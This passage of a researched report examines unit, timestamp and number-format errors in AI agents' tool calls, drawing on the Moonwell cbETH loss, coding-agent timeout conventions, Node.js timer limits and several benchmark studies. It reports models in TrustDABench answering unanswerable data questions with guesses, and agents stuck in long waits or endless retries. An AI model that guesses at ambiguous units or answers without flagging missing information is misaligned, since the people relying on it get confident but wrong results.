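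Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. This stopped new loans but not the liquidations. Moonwell could correct the oracle only after a vote and a compulsory waiting period, which together took five days. These steps protect users against hasty or malicious changes, but in this case they also delayed the correction of a known error.

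The $1.78 million covers only the protocol's losses. *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (The Cryptonomist, 2026) reports that a later compensation plan counted about 181 borrowers with net losses of $2.68 million. This exceeds the value of the 1,096 cbETH, so the plan presumably includes liquidations that the earlier count missed. Adding the two sums would count some losses twice. In the example above, the borrower's loss under the plan would be $2,199 and Moonwell's bad debt would be $999, although the bot gained only $2,199. If the borrower never repays the $999, Moonwell bears that part of the loss and the borrower bears only the other $1,200.

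### Whether the AI model made the mistake

The new configuration came from pull request 578, a proposed set of changes to Moonwell's code. A contributor with the username anajuliabit submitted it, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was listed as a co-author in the record of changes. On 17 February, a security auditor known as Pashov wrote on X that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code" and asked whether this was the first hack of "vibe-coded" code. Vibe coding means letting an AI model write software from short instructions and accepting the result with little review. Bitcoin Index's *The First AI-Coded DeFi Exploit* quotes Pashov's post.

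A co-author line shows that the model contributed to a set of changes, but not which parts it wrote. Rekt lists Claude's contributions: it fixed the handling of signed integers, stopped the software from deploying the same oracle twice, removed an unused import and added a test that the price is greater than zero. The list does not include the choice of price feed. Rekt still concludes that the AI made the error. Claude may have written the faulty setting, but the article's evidence supports only the weaker claim that Claude did not notice the error.

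The code tested whether the price was positive, and 1.12 passed. To catch the missing multiplication, a test would have had to compare the price with a plausible value for cbETH. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy made this criticism at the time, arguing that an automated test suite should catch such errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and that Moonwell had tests but none for a sensible price.

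Ohtamaa also gave the pull request to Claude and asked it which oracle address was incorrect and why. This was a much easier task than the original review because Claude already knew that an address was wrong, which Moonwell's reviewers would have had to suspect on their own.

GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, left four comments on the changes, human reviewers approved them, and 99.1% of the votes in Moonwell's governance process were in favour. Probably few voters examined the configuration of a single token. The contributor may not have had much time to examine it either, since Protos reports that the GitHub profile showed more than 1,000 saved changes in a week. Reading those carefully, at five minutes each, would take over 80 hours, though many may have been trivial.

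Pashov soon softened the accusation. He wrote that the human behind the AI decides and reviews the code, and acknowledged that a senior developer could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. He still criticized the lack of rigorous testing. His revised position fits the evidence better than his original accusation.

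The case was still recorded as an AI incident. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), lists the model's part in writing the code as a contributing factor but acknowledges that a human could have introduced the flaw. (The OECD does not present these entries as its official view.) A count of AI incidents based on such a database would include this case, although it was a unit error in software that an AI model helped to write. No agent misread a price in a tool call, and ordinary programs did all the damage once the code was running.

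### Telling a unit error from other causes

Moonwell's earlier loss of $3.7 million, in November 2025, did not come from the same missing multiplication, although Rekt says it did. By Rekt's own figures, Moonwell's oracle valued one wrsETH, another token backed by staked ether, at 1,649,934 ether, which was more than a million times too high. Leaving out a multiplication by the dollar price of ether would have made the price thousands of times too low. The more likely cause is a hack of another service, Balancer, which had disturbed the market from which the oracle took its rate.

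In August 2026, an attacker drained almost $9 million from Moonwell. It was Moonwell's fourth pricing-related loss in under a year, according to *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026). The attacker had reportedly spent $7 million to push up the market price of a thinly traded token and then borrowed against it. These purchases had made the quoted price too high, so correct units would not have prevented the loss. Of the four losses, only the one in February 2026 is known to have come from a wrong unit.

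People also make this mistake without AI. On 6 February 2026, the South Korean exchange Bithumb meant to give customers about 2,000 won ($1.37) each in a promotion but credited them with roughly 2,000 bitcoins each, according to AFP's *Crypto firm accidentally sends users $40-B in bitcoin* (2026). The Korea Times' *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (2026) reports that an employee had entered bitcoin instead of won. The total came to 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $44 billion, of which Bithumb recovered 99.7%, according to Reuters' *Korean Crypto Exchange Accidentally Gave Away $44 Billion Worth of Bitcoin* (2026). The number was right but the currency was wrong, so the payments were too large by a factor equal to the price of a bitcoin in won, roughly 100 million. The cause is easy to establish because Bithumb knew what prizes it had planned to pay, whereas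 Branch had no such record for Lobstar Wilde and had to work backwards from the amount sent.

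## Timeouts, delays and timestamps in seconds or milliseconds

Agents often have to specify times in their tool calls, such as how long a command may run, how long to wait before a retry, how long to cache data, when to start a scheduled job, or how far back to search. Most software counts these in seconds or milliseconds, so an agent that confuses the two is off by a factor of 1,000. A wrong timeout usually wastes some time, but a wrong age limit in a deletion rule can destroy data.

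### Coding agents that disagree about "timeout"

A coding agent runs commands on a computer, and each command has a timeout, the longest it may run before the software intervenes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the tool for running commands has an optional `timeout` argument in milliseconds. Anthropic gives the example 120000, which is two minutes. The equivalent tool in agenix, another coding agent, has a `timeout` argument in seconds, with a default of 120.

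Claude Code uses both units. Users can attach hooks, commands that run automatically at set moments, such as before each tool call. A hook also has a `timeout` field, but this one is in seconds. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the same field is in milliseconds and defaults to 60000, according to Google's *Hooks reference*. Gemini CLI also supplies one of Claude Code's variables under its original name, which Google says is "for compatibility", so some users probably move hooks between the two. A hook copied from Claude Code with a timeout of 30 would time out after 0.03 seconds in Gemini CLI. A hook copied the other way with a timeout of 60000 would be allowed to run for 16 hours and 40 minutes.

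*HOOKS README*, a community guide to Claude Code's hooks, seems to contain this mistake. It lists timeouts of 5000 and 30000, which in seconds are 83 minutes and more than eight hours. The intended values were probably 5 and 30 seconds. The mistake is harmless here because these hooks run in the background, where Claude Code doesn't enforce the timeout.

The developers of such tools can lose track of the unit too. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one version of the command tool had a `timeout` argument with no description. A comment in the code gave the unit as seconds, but the variable just below it was named `timeout_ms`. A later change, *Small updates to ensure shell consistency*, corrected the comment to milliseconds, renamed the argument `timeout_ms` and added a description with the unit. Codex still accepts the old name, so a model that still writes `timeout: 30` gets a timeout of 30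 milliseconds.

### When a wrong timeout does harm

A timeout of 30 in a millisecond field stops a job after 0.03 seconds, which is too short for most commands, and the cause of the failure isn't always obvious. In *Local shell commands on Windows can time out immediately*, a user named ni chun reported that an agent called Alma could not run `echo hello`, which only prints a word. Running the program as an administrator didn't help. The user then found that Alma apparently took the model's timeout of 10, a correct value in seconds, and passed it unchanged to a function that counts in milliseconds. Multiplying the value by 1,000 fixed the problem.

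Claude Code makes the mistake easier to diagnose by reporting the timeout in seconds. It moves most commands that time out to the background, where they keep running, and Anthropic gives the resulting message as "Command did not complete within its 120s timeout". An agent that sent 120 to mean two minutes would see that its limit had been a fraction of a second. The message might also cause confusion, because the model reads 120 seconds but has to write 120000 in its next call.

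An error message doesn't help if the agent just repeats the call. In *GitHub Copilot Coding Agent times out during long-running pre-commit checks*, a user described an agent that repeatedly hit a limit of five or six minutes and never stopped retrying. That limit was built into the product and had nothing to do with units, but an agent that reacted the same way to a timeout of 0.03 seconds would retry much faster.

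The opposite mistake, entering 30000 in a seconds field, sets a limit of eight hours and 20 minutes. This is often harmless, because a command that needs 20 seconds still takes 20 seconds, but it matters when a command hangs. Some tools cap the timeout. Claude Code caps it at ten minutes by default, and open-agent-tools-coder's *Source code for oats.tool.bash* caps it at 600 seconds. Neither rejects the call, so the agent may never detect that it used the wrong unit.

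A maximum timeout also interferes with long jobs. ConnectOnion's *Ten minutes was not a timeout policy* (2026) explains why one framework for building agents removed its maximum. An agent may need to start a second agent that edits files, runs tests and waits for a remote build, which can legitimately take longer than the old limit. The tool now passes on whatever number of seconds the caller writes. This is reasonable for callers who know the unit, but if a caller writes 30000 and means milliseconds, a hung command can now run for more than eight hours before it times out.

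A short timeout on a hook could be more serious, because some hooks are safety checks. If a hook that inspects the user's message times out, Claude Code by default cancels it and lets the message through. Claude Code measures this timeout in seconds, so a unit error there would probably make the timeout too long. Gemini CLI uses milliseconds, so a check copied from Claude Code with a timeout of 30 would almost never finish. If Gemini CLI continues after a timeout, as it does after most other hook failures, the safety check would almost never block anything.

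### Delays that are too long or too short

Unlike a timeout, a delay always makes the software wait the full time. In *Agent is waiting seconds instead of milliseconsd*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that its agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had decided to wait 3,000 and then 5,000 seconds while testing a web page. A member of Cursor's staff checked the logs, found no tool call longer than 26 seconds, and concluded that the model had only mentioned these waits in its text. But the user said the agent had been waiting until it was forcibly stopped, and that it had just happened again. A second screenshot persuaded the staff member that "Wait 3000s" came from the tool.

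The user suspected that the agent had meant milliseconds. This is likely, because three or five seconds is a normal time to let a page load and 50 or 83 minutes is far too long. But the thread doesn't include the tool call or the model's notes, so the intended wait can only be inferred from the number. The staff member said Cursor had since improved its prompt to teach the model reasonable values.

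Delays that are too short can enlarge an action. In an invented example, an agent sets a program to pause five seconds between attempts to reach a busy server, but writes 5 in a millisecond field. The pause shrinks by a factor of 1,000. The rate of requests rises by less if each attempt must finish before the next pause begins. With a pause of d seconds and attempts that take r seconds:

increase in rate = (d + r) ÷ (d/1000 + r)

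If each attempt takes 0.2 seconds, the program retries about 25 times as often as intended (5.2 ÷ 0.205). The rate approaches 1,000 times the intended one only when the server answers or refuses almost instantly. A limit of five attempts would protect the server, but the program would use them all in about a second and give up before a ten-second fault had cleared.

Cache lifetimes can also be set too long or too short. Suppose an agent is setting a shop's cache to keep supplier prices for five minutes. If it writes 300000 in a seconds field, the shop uses old prices for about three and a half days. If it writes 300 in a millisecond field, the shop fetches new prices almost every time, which is slower and may cost more but gives correct prices. For scheduled jobs, tianpan.co notes that a model asked to do something "in five minutes" might write 300 or 300000. If the user wanted five minutes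 to reconsider an email before it was sent, writing 300 in a millisecond field would send it almost immediately.

### Node.js delays that are too large to store

In some software, a delay that is too long can also cause an immediate action. The `setTimeout` function in Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript, runs code after a delay given in milliseconds. If the delay is larger than 2,147,483,647 (about 24.9 days), the largest number that fits in a signed 32-bit integer, Node.js sets it to 1 millisecond. A delay of 30 days is 2,592,000,000 milliseconds, so a program that should delete an old backup in 30 days would delete it after one millisecond, even though the unit and the arithmetic are both right.

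The limit makes the effect of a unit error hard to predict. Suppose a tool takes seconds and multiplies by 1,000 for `setTimeout`, but the agent sends milliseconds. For an intended delay of 30 minutes, the agent sends 1,800,000, which the tool converts to 1.8 billion milliseconds, or almost 21 days. An intended delay of 40 minutes becomes 2.4 billion milliseconds, which exceeds the limit, so the job runs immediately. The same happens for any intended delay longer than about 35 minutes and 47 seconds.

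Node.js also sets delays below 1 to 1. This affects programs that calculate a delay by subtracting the current time from a target time. If the target is in seconds and the current time is in milliseconds, the result is a large negative number. If the target is in milliseconds and the current time is in seconds, the result is far above the limit. The job runs immediately in both cases.

According to the Node.js documentation, the same rule applies to `setInterval`, which repeats a job. A reminder email scheduled for every 30 days would instead go out as fast as the program could send it, up to about 1,000 times a second.

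### Timestamps and deletion rules

Programs usually store a date as a Unix timestamp, a count of the time since the start of 1970. Some count in seconds, others in milliseconds or microseconds. Midnight (UTC) on 5 December 2026 is 1796428800 in seconds. A program that expects milliseconds reads this as 20.8 days, which gives 21 January 1970. The same moment in milliseconds is 1796428800000, and a program that expects seconds reads it as a date around the year 58,900. (tianpan.co gives the error as about 40 years, which is much too small.)

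A person would spot these absurd dates at once, but a program that only compares dates accepts them. In a search for orders placed since yesterday, a date in 1970 returns every order the shop has ever had. If the agent then sends an apology to each customer in the results, it writes to everyone who has ever ordered. A date in the year 58,900 returns nothing, and the agent may report that there were no orders, which looks like a normal answer.

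For a deletion rule, the direction of the danger depends on how the rule expresses the time. Suppose an agent wants to delete log files more than 30 days old, again on 5 December 2026. Some tools take an age limit and others a cutoff date:

| Number the agent sends | Unit the tool expects | Rule the tool applies | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit 2592000, in seconds | milliseconds | older than 43 minutes | nearly all |
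| Age limit 2592000000, in milliseconds | seconds | older than 82 years | none |
| Cutoff 1793836800, in seconds | milliseconds | before 21 January 1970 | none |
| Cutoff 1793836800000, in milliseconds | seconds | before about the year 58,800 | all |

Sending seconds to a millisecond field therefore deletes the files under one design but not the other. Errors that delete nothing can still do harm eventually, because the disk fills up or the company keeps personal data it had promised to erase.

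A present-day timestamp has ten digits in seconds and 13 in milliseconds, so its length shows which unit it uses. A duration such as 30 could be in either unit. Dates written out in full, such as 2026-12-05T00:00:00Z, avoid the problem.

### What happens when a model's own reasoning changes the unit

An agent may also pick up the wrong unit from an intermediate result, such as a duration that an earlier step gave in seconds when the task is in minutes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested how well models handle this. They gave 13 models the first steps of worked solutions to school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, and each model completed a correct version and an altered one. They used 100 randomly chosen problems for each type of alteration.

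The unit alteration switched a step of the solution to a unit the problem didn't need. In one problem, a man jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the task is to find the total in hours. The original solution continued with 240 minutes, and the altered one with 14,400 seconds. The two figures are equal, so a model could still reach the right answer by noticing the unit and converting back.

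Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2%. Ministral 3B, the smallest model, fell from 83% to 50%, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 97% to 77%. Most of the larger models recovered well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost two percentage points and Mistral Large lost one, but GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 91%. With only 100 problems each, many of these differences could be chance. Only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini were statistically significant, and GPT-4o-mini's only at the 90% level.

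One of GPT-4o-mini's failures closely resembles a representation error in a tool call. The problem was to find how many minutes it takes to wash 64 windows, and the altered step gave the time as 9,600 seconds. The model calculated the correct 160 minutes, then converted this back to seconds and output 9600. The duration was right, but a tool that takes its input in minutes would have received a number 60 times too large.

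Claude Sonnet 4.5 got another problem right for a partly wrong reason. The altered step correctly converted three hours to 10,800 seconds, but the model called this figure incorrect and replaced it with 180 minutes. Distrusting the unexpected unit was enough to reach the right answer here, but an agent that rejected correct tool results in this way could cause other errors.

Larger models handled changed units better, but size helped less than it did with arithmetic mistakes. The researchers measured robustness as accuracy on the altered solutions divided by accuracy on the correct ones. For each tenfold increase in model size, robustness rose by 0.065 when they changed the unit and by 0.194 when they inserted a false calculation. These figures are rough, because the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models are guesses. The trend for units also seems to depend heavily on the weakest small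 models, since two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, lost seven and six points, slightly less than GPT-5.2.

Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that models should not track units without an external check. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, many of the questions never specified a unit for the answer. If a problem asks only "How long will it take?", 9,600 seconds is correct but is scored as wrong. The result may apply best to tools like the early Codex one, where the argument was called `timeout` and the model had to guess the unit.

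## Experiments that state the same quantity in other units and in scientific notation

In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026), unlike Aravindan and Kejriwal, named the answer's unit in every prompt and changed only how the question stated its quantities. When the question used a smaller unit, one of the five systems tested was wrong 30% of the time, and most of its wrong answers were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. All five systems also gave hundreds of right answers that the scoring program could not read.

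### Several versions of one problem

Atta-Duncan's software generated 3,600 short word problems from six templates, such as adding two volumes or finding the total length of several boards. It stored every quantity as an exact fraction, so rounding could not make a right answer look wrong. It then rewrote the problems in five ways, with 1,000 rewritten prompts for each:

- a decimal as a fraction (0.5 became 1/2)
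- an integer in scientific notation (8230 became 8.23 × 10^3)
- a decimal as a percentage (0.25 became 25%)
- a small integer as a word (12 became twelve)
- a quantity in a smaller unit (2 metres became 200 centimetres)

With the originals, this makes 8,600 prompts. The unit versions still required the answer in the larger unit, so the model had to convert.

The five systems were Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B at two levels of compression, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many current models can write long notes before they answer, which is called reasoning. Atta-Duncan switched reasoning off for every system except GPT-OSS, which cannot run without it and used its low setting. The other systems could still write out steps in their answers.

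The study's strictest measure, called orbit correctness, counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every version of it right:

orbit correctness = problems with every version right ÷ all problems

The systems solved between 96.9% and 99.6% of the problems in their original wording, but their orbit correctness was only 84.8% to 98.1%. Some drop is expected because each extra version is another chance to fail. With an average of 2.4 versions per problem, a model that got each version right 99% of the time, independently, would get every version right on about 98% of problems. GPT-OSS's 98.1% is therefore little evidence that the form of the question affects its accuracy, while Mistral's 84.8% is strong evidence of such an effect.

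| System | Original wording | Smaller unit | Fraction | Scientific notation, strict parser | Scientific notation, after the parser fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 99.8% | 91.5% | 34.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5% | 99.7% | 92.8% | 14.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.0% | 22.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 1.7% | 98.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 69.9% | 87.4% | 0.5% | 99.6% |

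### How centimetres became metres

Mistral Small 4 answered 98.0% of the unit problems correctly in their original units but only 69.9% when they were rewritten in smaller units. The other four systems scored at least 97.1% on the rewritten problems.

In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the question asks for the total length in metres. Mistral correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3630 centimetres, but on the next line it gave its final answer as "3630 meters". The correct answer is 36.3 metres, so Mistral's answer was 100 times the correct length.

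The working shows the right length with its unit, so this is a representation error. A type check on a tool call would have passed the value, but a plausibility check might have caught it, since each board would have to be 330 metres long.

Of Mistral's 301 errors on the unit problems, 96 were off by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. Atta-Duncan suggests that the model gave the number of small units as if it were the number of larger units, as it did with the boards. At least 96 of the errors need another explanation, because the test converts only centimetres to metres (a factor of 100), metres to kilometres and millilitres to litres (both factors of 1,000). The model may have tried to convert and moved the decimal point the wrong number of places. Mistral probably forgot to convert in some cases and converted wrongly in others, and these errors need different remedies.

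Mistral's errors also depended heavily on the type of problem. It got 98.0% right when adding volumes, 93.5% when subtracting distances, 61.0% when finding a fraction of a container's capacity, and 44.3% on the boards and similar problems. Adding volumes and finding a fraction of a capacity both require converting millilitres to litres, so the model could evidently do that conversion. The two weak types both involve multiplication, but it isn't clear why this should matter, because adding and then converting takes just as many steps.

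Mistral also typically answered unit problems in just 11 text tokens, barely enough for the final line, while the Qwen systems typically wrote between 168 and 205. Mistral may have failed partly because it usually skipped the written working. But working doesn't guarantee a right answer. When the question contained fractions, Mistral typically wrote 109 text tokens and still got only 87.4% of those problems right.

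### Right answers that the parser rejected

Atta-Duncan's parser, the code that turns text into data such as numbers, accepted ordinary digits (14940) and the e-notation programmers use (1.494e4). It did not accept the same number in the form scientists use (1.494 × 10^4). The prompt asked only for a number and a unit, without listing the accepted forms.

When the question used scientific notation, the models usually answered in scientific notation, and the parser rejected most of the answers. Scores ranged from 0.5% to 34.7%. Atta-Duncan then added a step that rewrote forms such as 1.494 × 10^4 as 1.494e4 and ran the same parser on the same answers. Scores rose to between 88.6% and 99.6%, and Mistral went from the lowest score to the highest.

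Most of the remaining failures were answers that got cut off, and had little to do with notation. The two Qwen3.5-9B systems were limited to 1,024 text tokens per answer and reached that limit 85 and 110 times on these problems. Excluding the cut-off answers, they would have scored 98.6% and 99.6%.

The first set of scores is weak evidence that these models can't add large volumes, because the strict parser accepted at least 99.6% of every system's answers when the same problems used ordinary digits. The failure occurred only when a model copied the question's notation and the parser didn't accept it. A failed tool call is likewise weak evidence that the model had the wrong number.

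An agent could do the same if a user asked it to order 1.2 × 10^4 litres of a liquid. If the tool's argument is a JSON number, strict mode prevents the problem, because JSON numbers can include an exponent, as in 1.2e4, but not a multiplication sign. If the argument is a string, as amounts of digital tokens usually are, a strict schema that requires only a string accepts 1.2 × 10^4, and the outcome depends on the receiving program.

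### How JavaScript can turn 1,000 ether into almost nothing

Atta-Duncan's parser at least rejected what it could not read. Some programs read part of a number and ignore the rest, which produces a silent error. JavaScript's `parseInt` function, which extracts an integer from text, reads digits until it meets a character that isn't one and then stops:

```javascript
parseInt("14940", 10)         // 14940
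parseInt("1.494e4", 10)       // 1
parseInt("1.494 × 10^4", 10)  // 1
Number("1.494e4")             // 14940
Number("1.494 × 10^4")        // NaN, "not a number"
```

A tool that used `parseInt` would turn an order for 14,940 litres, written in scientific notation, into an order for one litre. `Number`, another built-in function, reads e-notation correctly and returns "not a number" for the other form.

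The exponent need not come from the model. JavaScript itself switches to e-notation when it converts a number of 10^21 or more to text:

```javascript
String(999 * 1e18)     // "999000000000000000000"
String(1000 * 1e18)    // "1e+21"
parseInt("1e+21", 10)  // 1
```

Suppose an agent correctly asks a tool to send 1,000 ether, which is 10^21 atomic units. If the tool converted the amount to atomic units, stored it as text and read it back with `parseInt`, it would send one atomic unit. The same code handles 999 ether correctly, so a developer who tested only small transfers would not find the fault.

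Very small numbers can instead come out too large. JavaScript writes 0.0000005 as "5e-7", and `parseInt` turns this into 5. A developer who used `parseInt` to round an amount down to a whole number would expect 0 but get a number ten million times the original.

### Asking in three different forms

When a model in Atta-Duncan's study got a problem wrong, it almost never gave the same wrong answer to every version. No model did so on more than 0.3% of problems. It therefore seems promising to ask a model the same question in several forms and distrust the answer if the results differ. This check needs no answer key, so an agent could use it before making a real payment.

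Atta-Duncan tested this on 120 of the problems, 30 from each of four templates, using three methods that each made three calls per problem. The first method wrote the quantities in a different form in each call, for example as a decimal, as a fraction and in a smaller unit. The second changed only the wording, not the numbers or units. The third repeated the original prompt. The whole test took 9,000 calls.

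Changing the form of the quantities led to 122 disagreements in 1,200 sets of three answers. In 121 of these, the answer the method would have chosen, normally the one given twice, was right, so the disagreement was a false alarm. The other one flagged a real error. Changing the other words led to 15 disagreements, all false alarms. For both methods, whenever all three answers agreed, they were right.

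A company that held back a payment at every disagreement would therefore review about one payment in ten to find a single mistake. The models made so few errors on these problems that almost any alarm would have been false. The test also left out scientific notation, so it did not measure disagreements caused by that format.

The term "false alarm" slightly understates the method's value, however. If three answers disagree, at least one must be wrong or unreadable, and the other two can outvote it. In this test, the original wording was usually the easy version. If a user had instead asked about the boards in centimetres, an agent that asked the model only once might have acted on a wrong answer. Asking in two more forms could have corrected it. Atta-Duncan's test didn't measure how often this would happen, because it counted an alarm as useful only when the chosen answer was wrong.

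### Comparing quantities in different notations or units

An agent may also have to compare two quantities, for example to check a payment against a spending limit. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested models on questions such as which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580. The models made no mistakes when both numbers used the same notation. When the notations differed, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50% to 70% of the time (chance is 50%), and GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time.

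The small models seem to have had the information they needed to pick the larger number. Yuchi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the larger number from a model's internal activity, and the classifier was right at least 93% of the time for every small model. Some of the low scores look more like the result of imitating the one solved example in the prompt than of misjudging a number's size. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position as the example's answer, and it switched to the other position when the researchers reversed the example.

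The models did worst when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other. On those pairs, the small models did no better than chance, and GPT-4.1 and its smaller version were right 75% to 85% of the time.

Units cause a similar difficulty. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to compare lengths or masses, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. One can settle such a question by adding two differences, one for the numbers and one for the units:

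margin = (log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The logarithms are base 10, and 0.01 and 1 are the sizes of the two units in metres. A negative margin means the second length is greater. Here 110 cm has the larger number and 1.2 m has the larger unit, by almost the same factor. The models made most of their mistakes in cases like this.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict which answer a model would prefer. When the two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, how much they actually differed explained only 2% of the variation in one 4-billion-parameter model's preferences. Two simple cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%. Altering the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to these cues changed its answers as predicted more often than altering those that corresponded to other candidates,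 such as each length on a common scale. This suggests that the model relied more on comparing the numbers and units separately than on converting both lengths to one unit, though the researchers do not rule out that it did both.

The study did not test money, but if the same holds there, a model that doesn't write out its working might struggle to say whether 4,900 cents exceeds a $50 limit. It should do much better with 490,000 cents, because the difference in the numbers is much larger than the difference in the units. Such a check would catch hundredfold errors more reliably than small overruns.

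### Answers in less familiar currencies and measures

A model's accuracy also depends on which unit it must use. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models for facts such as a country's GDP per person, the price of a food or the distance between two cities. When the question named no currency, the models gave GDP in US dollars 80% of the time. The researchers then asked for the same facts in other units, including 112 currencies.

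Scores were based on each answer's percentage error, so a score of 75 means answers were off by about 25% on average. The large models, with at least 70 billion parameters, scored 75 in dollars but only about 21 in other currencies. When they were prompted to explain their answer first, their score in other currencies rose to about 75, but each of those answers cost about 300% more. The smaller models' score in other currencies rose only from 12 to 30, compared with 53 in dollars.

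These errors are only partly about units. To give Germany's GDP per person in Eritrean nakfa, a model has to remember the figure in dollars, remember the exchange rate and multiply. An agent that makes a payment can normally look up the figure and the rate. The scoring also can't distinguish a wrong exchange rate from a dollar figure labelled as nakfa. The second mistake would be closer to the errors in tool calls.

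The results support one part of the explanation on tianpan.co, that models fall back on the convention most common in their training text. When the models explained their currency answers, they started from dollars 91% of the time. But starting from a familiar unit did no harm when a large model wrote out the conversion, so the error seems to come from skipping the conversion rather than from the default.

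### Tables whose units change

Agents often read quantities from tables, where the unit may appear only in a column heading. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models spreadsheets and other data files, together with tools for running code. They changed the files in twelve ways that should not affect the answer. One change converted a whole column to another unit, such as kilograms to grams, and updated its label. They used it only where ignoring it would lead to a different final answer. This would exclude, for example, a question about each product's share of the total weight, where the unit cancels out.

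Shi and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original file and counted how often it failed with a changed one. On average, Claude Sonnet 5 failed 9.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 13.2% and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest model, 37.0%. These rates combine all twelve kinds of change, and only 15 of the benchmark's 2,340 test cases changed a unit, so they are almost no evidence of how well the models handle units. A single extra failure would raise a model's failure rate on units alone by at least 6.7 percentage points. The most harmful change for every model was adding extra rows, such as totals or samples, that the model should have left out of its analysis.

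Another part of the benchmark is relevant to tools that do not specify a unit. The researchers made questions unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary column or giving two different columns the same heading. The right response was to refuse or ask for clarification. GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 24 out of 100, but even it usually answered anyway. For duplicate headings and contradictory values, the average across all models was below 1. An agent that behaved the same way with the bare-bones refund tool would guess between dollars and cents without asking, although none of these changes removed a unit label.

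### From small models to frontier models

Most of the systems in these experiments are much smaller than the models behind the best current agents, but size alone does not predict unit errors. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest in Atta-Duncan's study, got 99.8% of the unit problems right. Mistral Small 4 did far worse, although it has 119 billion parameters and uses 6.5 billion of them for each text token. All five systems ran in compressed form, and Atta-Duncan had no uncompressed version for comparison, so compression may have contributed to Mistral's result. Neither Mistral's errors nor the other four systems' better results show how often frontier models confuse centimetres with metres.

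Written reasoning probably matters more than size, at least once a model is reasonably capable. In Bui and colleagues' study, it nearly eliminated the currency gap for large models. In sample answers examined by Sasaki and colleagues, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking often converted the units explicitly, sometimes in both directions. A frontier agent that reasons before each tool call should therefore make far fewer conversion mistakes than Mistral did. A developer who turns reasoning off to save money or time loses some of this protection.

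Larger models have still made some mistakes without tools. When Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the unit partway through a solution, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each lost three percentage points. These drops could be due to chance, and both models are older than the current frontier. An agent that can run code can use it to do the multiplication, but the agent still has to choose the right conversion factor.

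The parser problem, by contrast, doesn't depend on a lack of ability. Mistral got 99.6% of the problems in scientific notation right, but the strict parser rejected nearly all of its answers. A stronger model that copied the user's notation into a text field would have the same problem.

All of these tests are easier than real tool calls in one respect. Atta-Duncan's prompts name the unit of every quantity and of the answer within a few lines. When an agent makes a payment, the unit may be far back in the prompt or missing. A near-perfect score on the boards problem shows that a model can convert centimetres to metres when told to answer in metres, but not that it would notice that a tool requires metres.

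## Decimal commas, thousands separators and words for large numbers

The string "1.234" means a little over one in American notation but 1,234 in German notation, which groups digits with a period and marks decimals with a comma. An agent that applies the wrong convention is off by a factor of 1,000, even if it has the right currency and unit. The software behind a tool can make the same mistake after the agent has read the number correctly. Words such as "lakh" and "billion" cause similar errors, because languages name different powers of ten and sometimes use the same name for different ones.

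### Which strings are ambiguous

A number is ambiguous if it has a single separator with one to three digits before it and exactly three after it. The separator could then mark either thousands or decimals, so "1.234" and "1,234" each have two readings. Most other strings have only one sensible reading:

- "1.234,56" has two different separators, and the last one must mark the decimals.
- "1.234.567" repeats its separator, which a decimal mark never does.
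- "12.50" has two digits after the separator, but the last group of a grouped number has three.
- "0.125" begins with a zero, which a grouped number does not.
- "1234.567" has four digits before the separator, so its writer was not grouping digits.

Context resolves many ambiguous cases. Prices in euros or dollars rarely have three decimals, so "1.250 EUR" almost certainly means 1250 euros. Kuwaiti dinars do have three decimals, and *Money Parser*, the documentation of a Python library that extracts prices from text, lists such currencies as a limitation. Weights can also have three decimals, so a parcel of "1.250 kg" could weigh 1.25 kg or 1250 kg.

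Software also produces ambiguous strings from exact numbers. Babel, a Python library for regional formats, prints 1.2345 as "1.234" in US format and "1,234" in Swedish format, and prints 12345 as "12.345" in German format, according to its *Number Formatting* documentation. An agent that receives one of these strings from a tool has to know which region's format the tool used.

### What common parsing functions return

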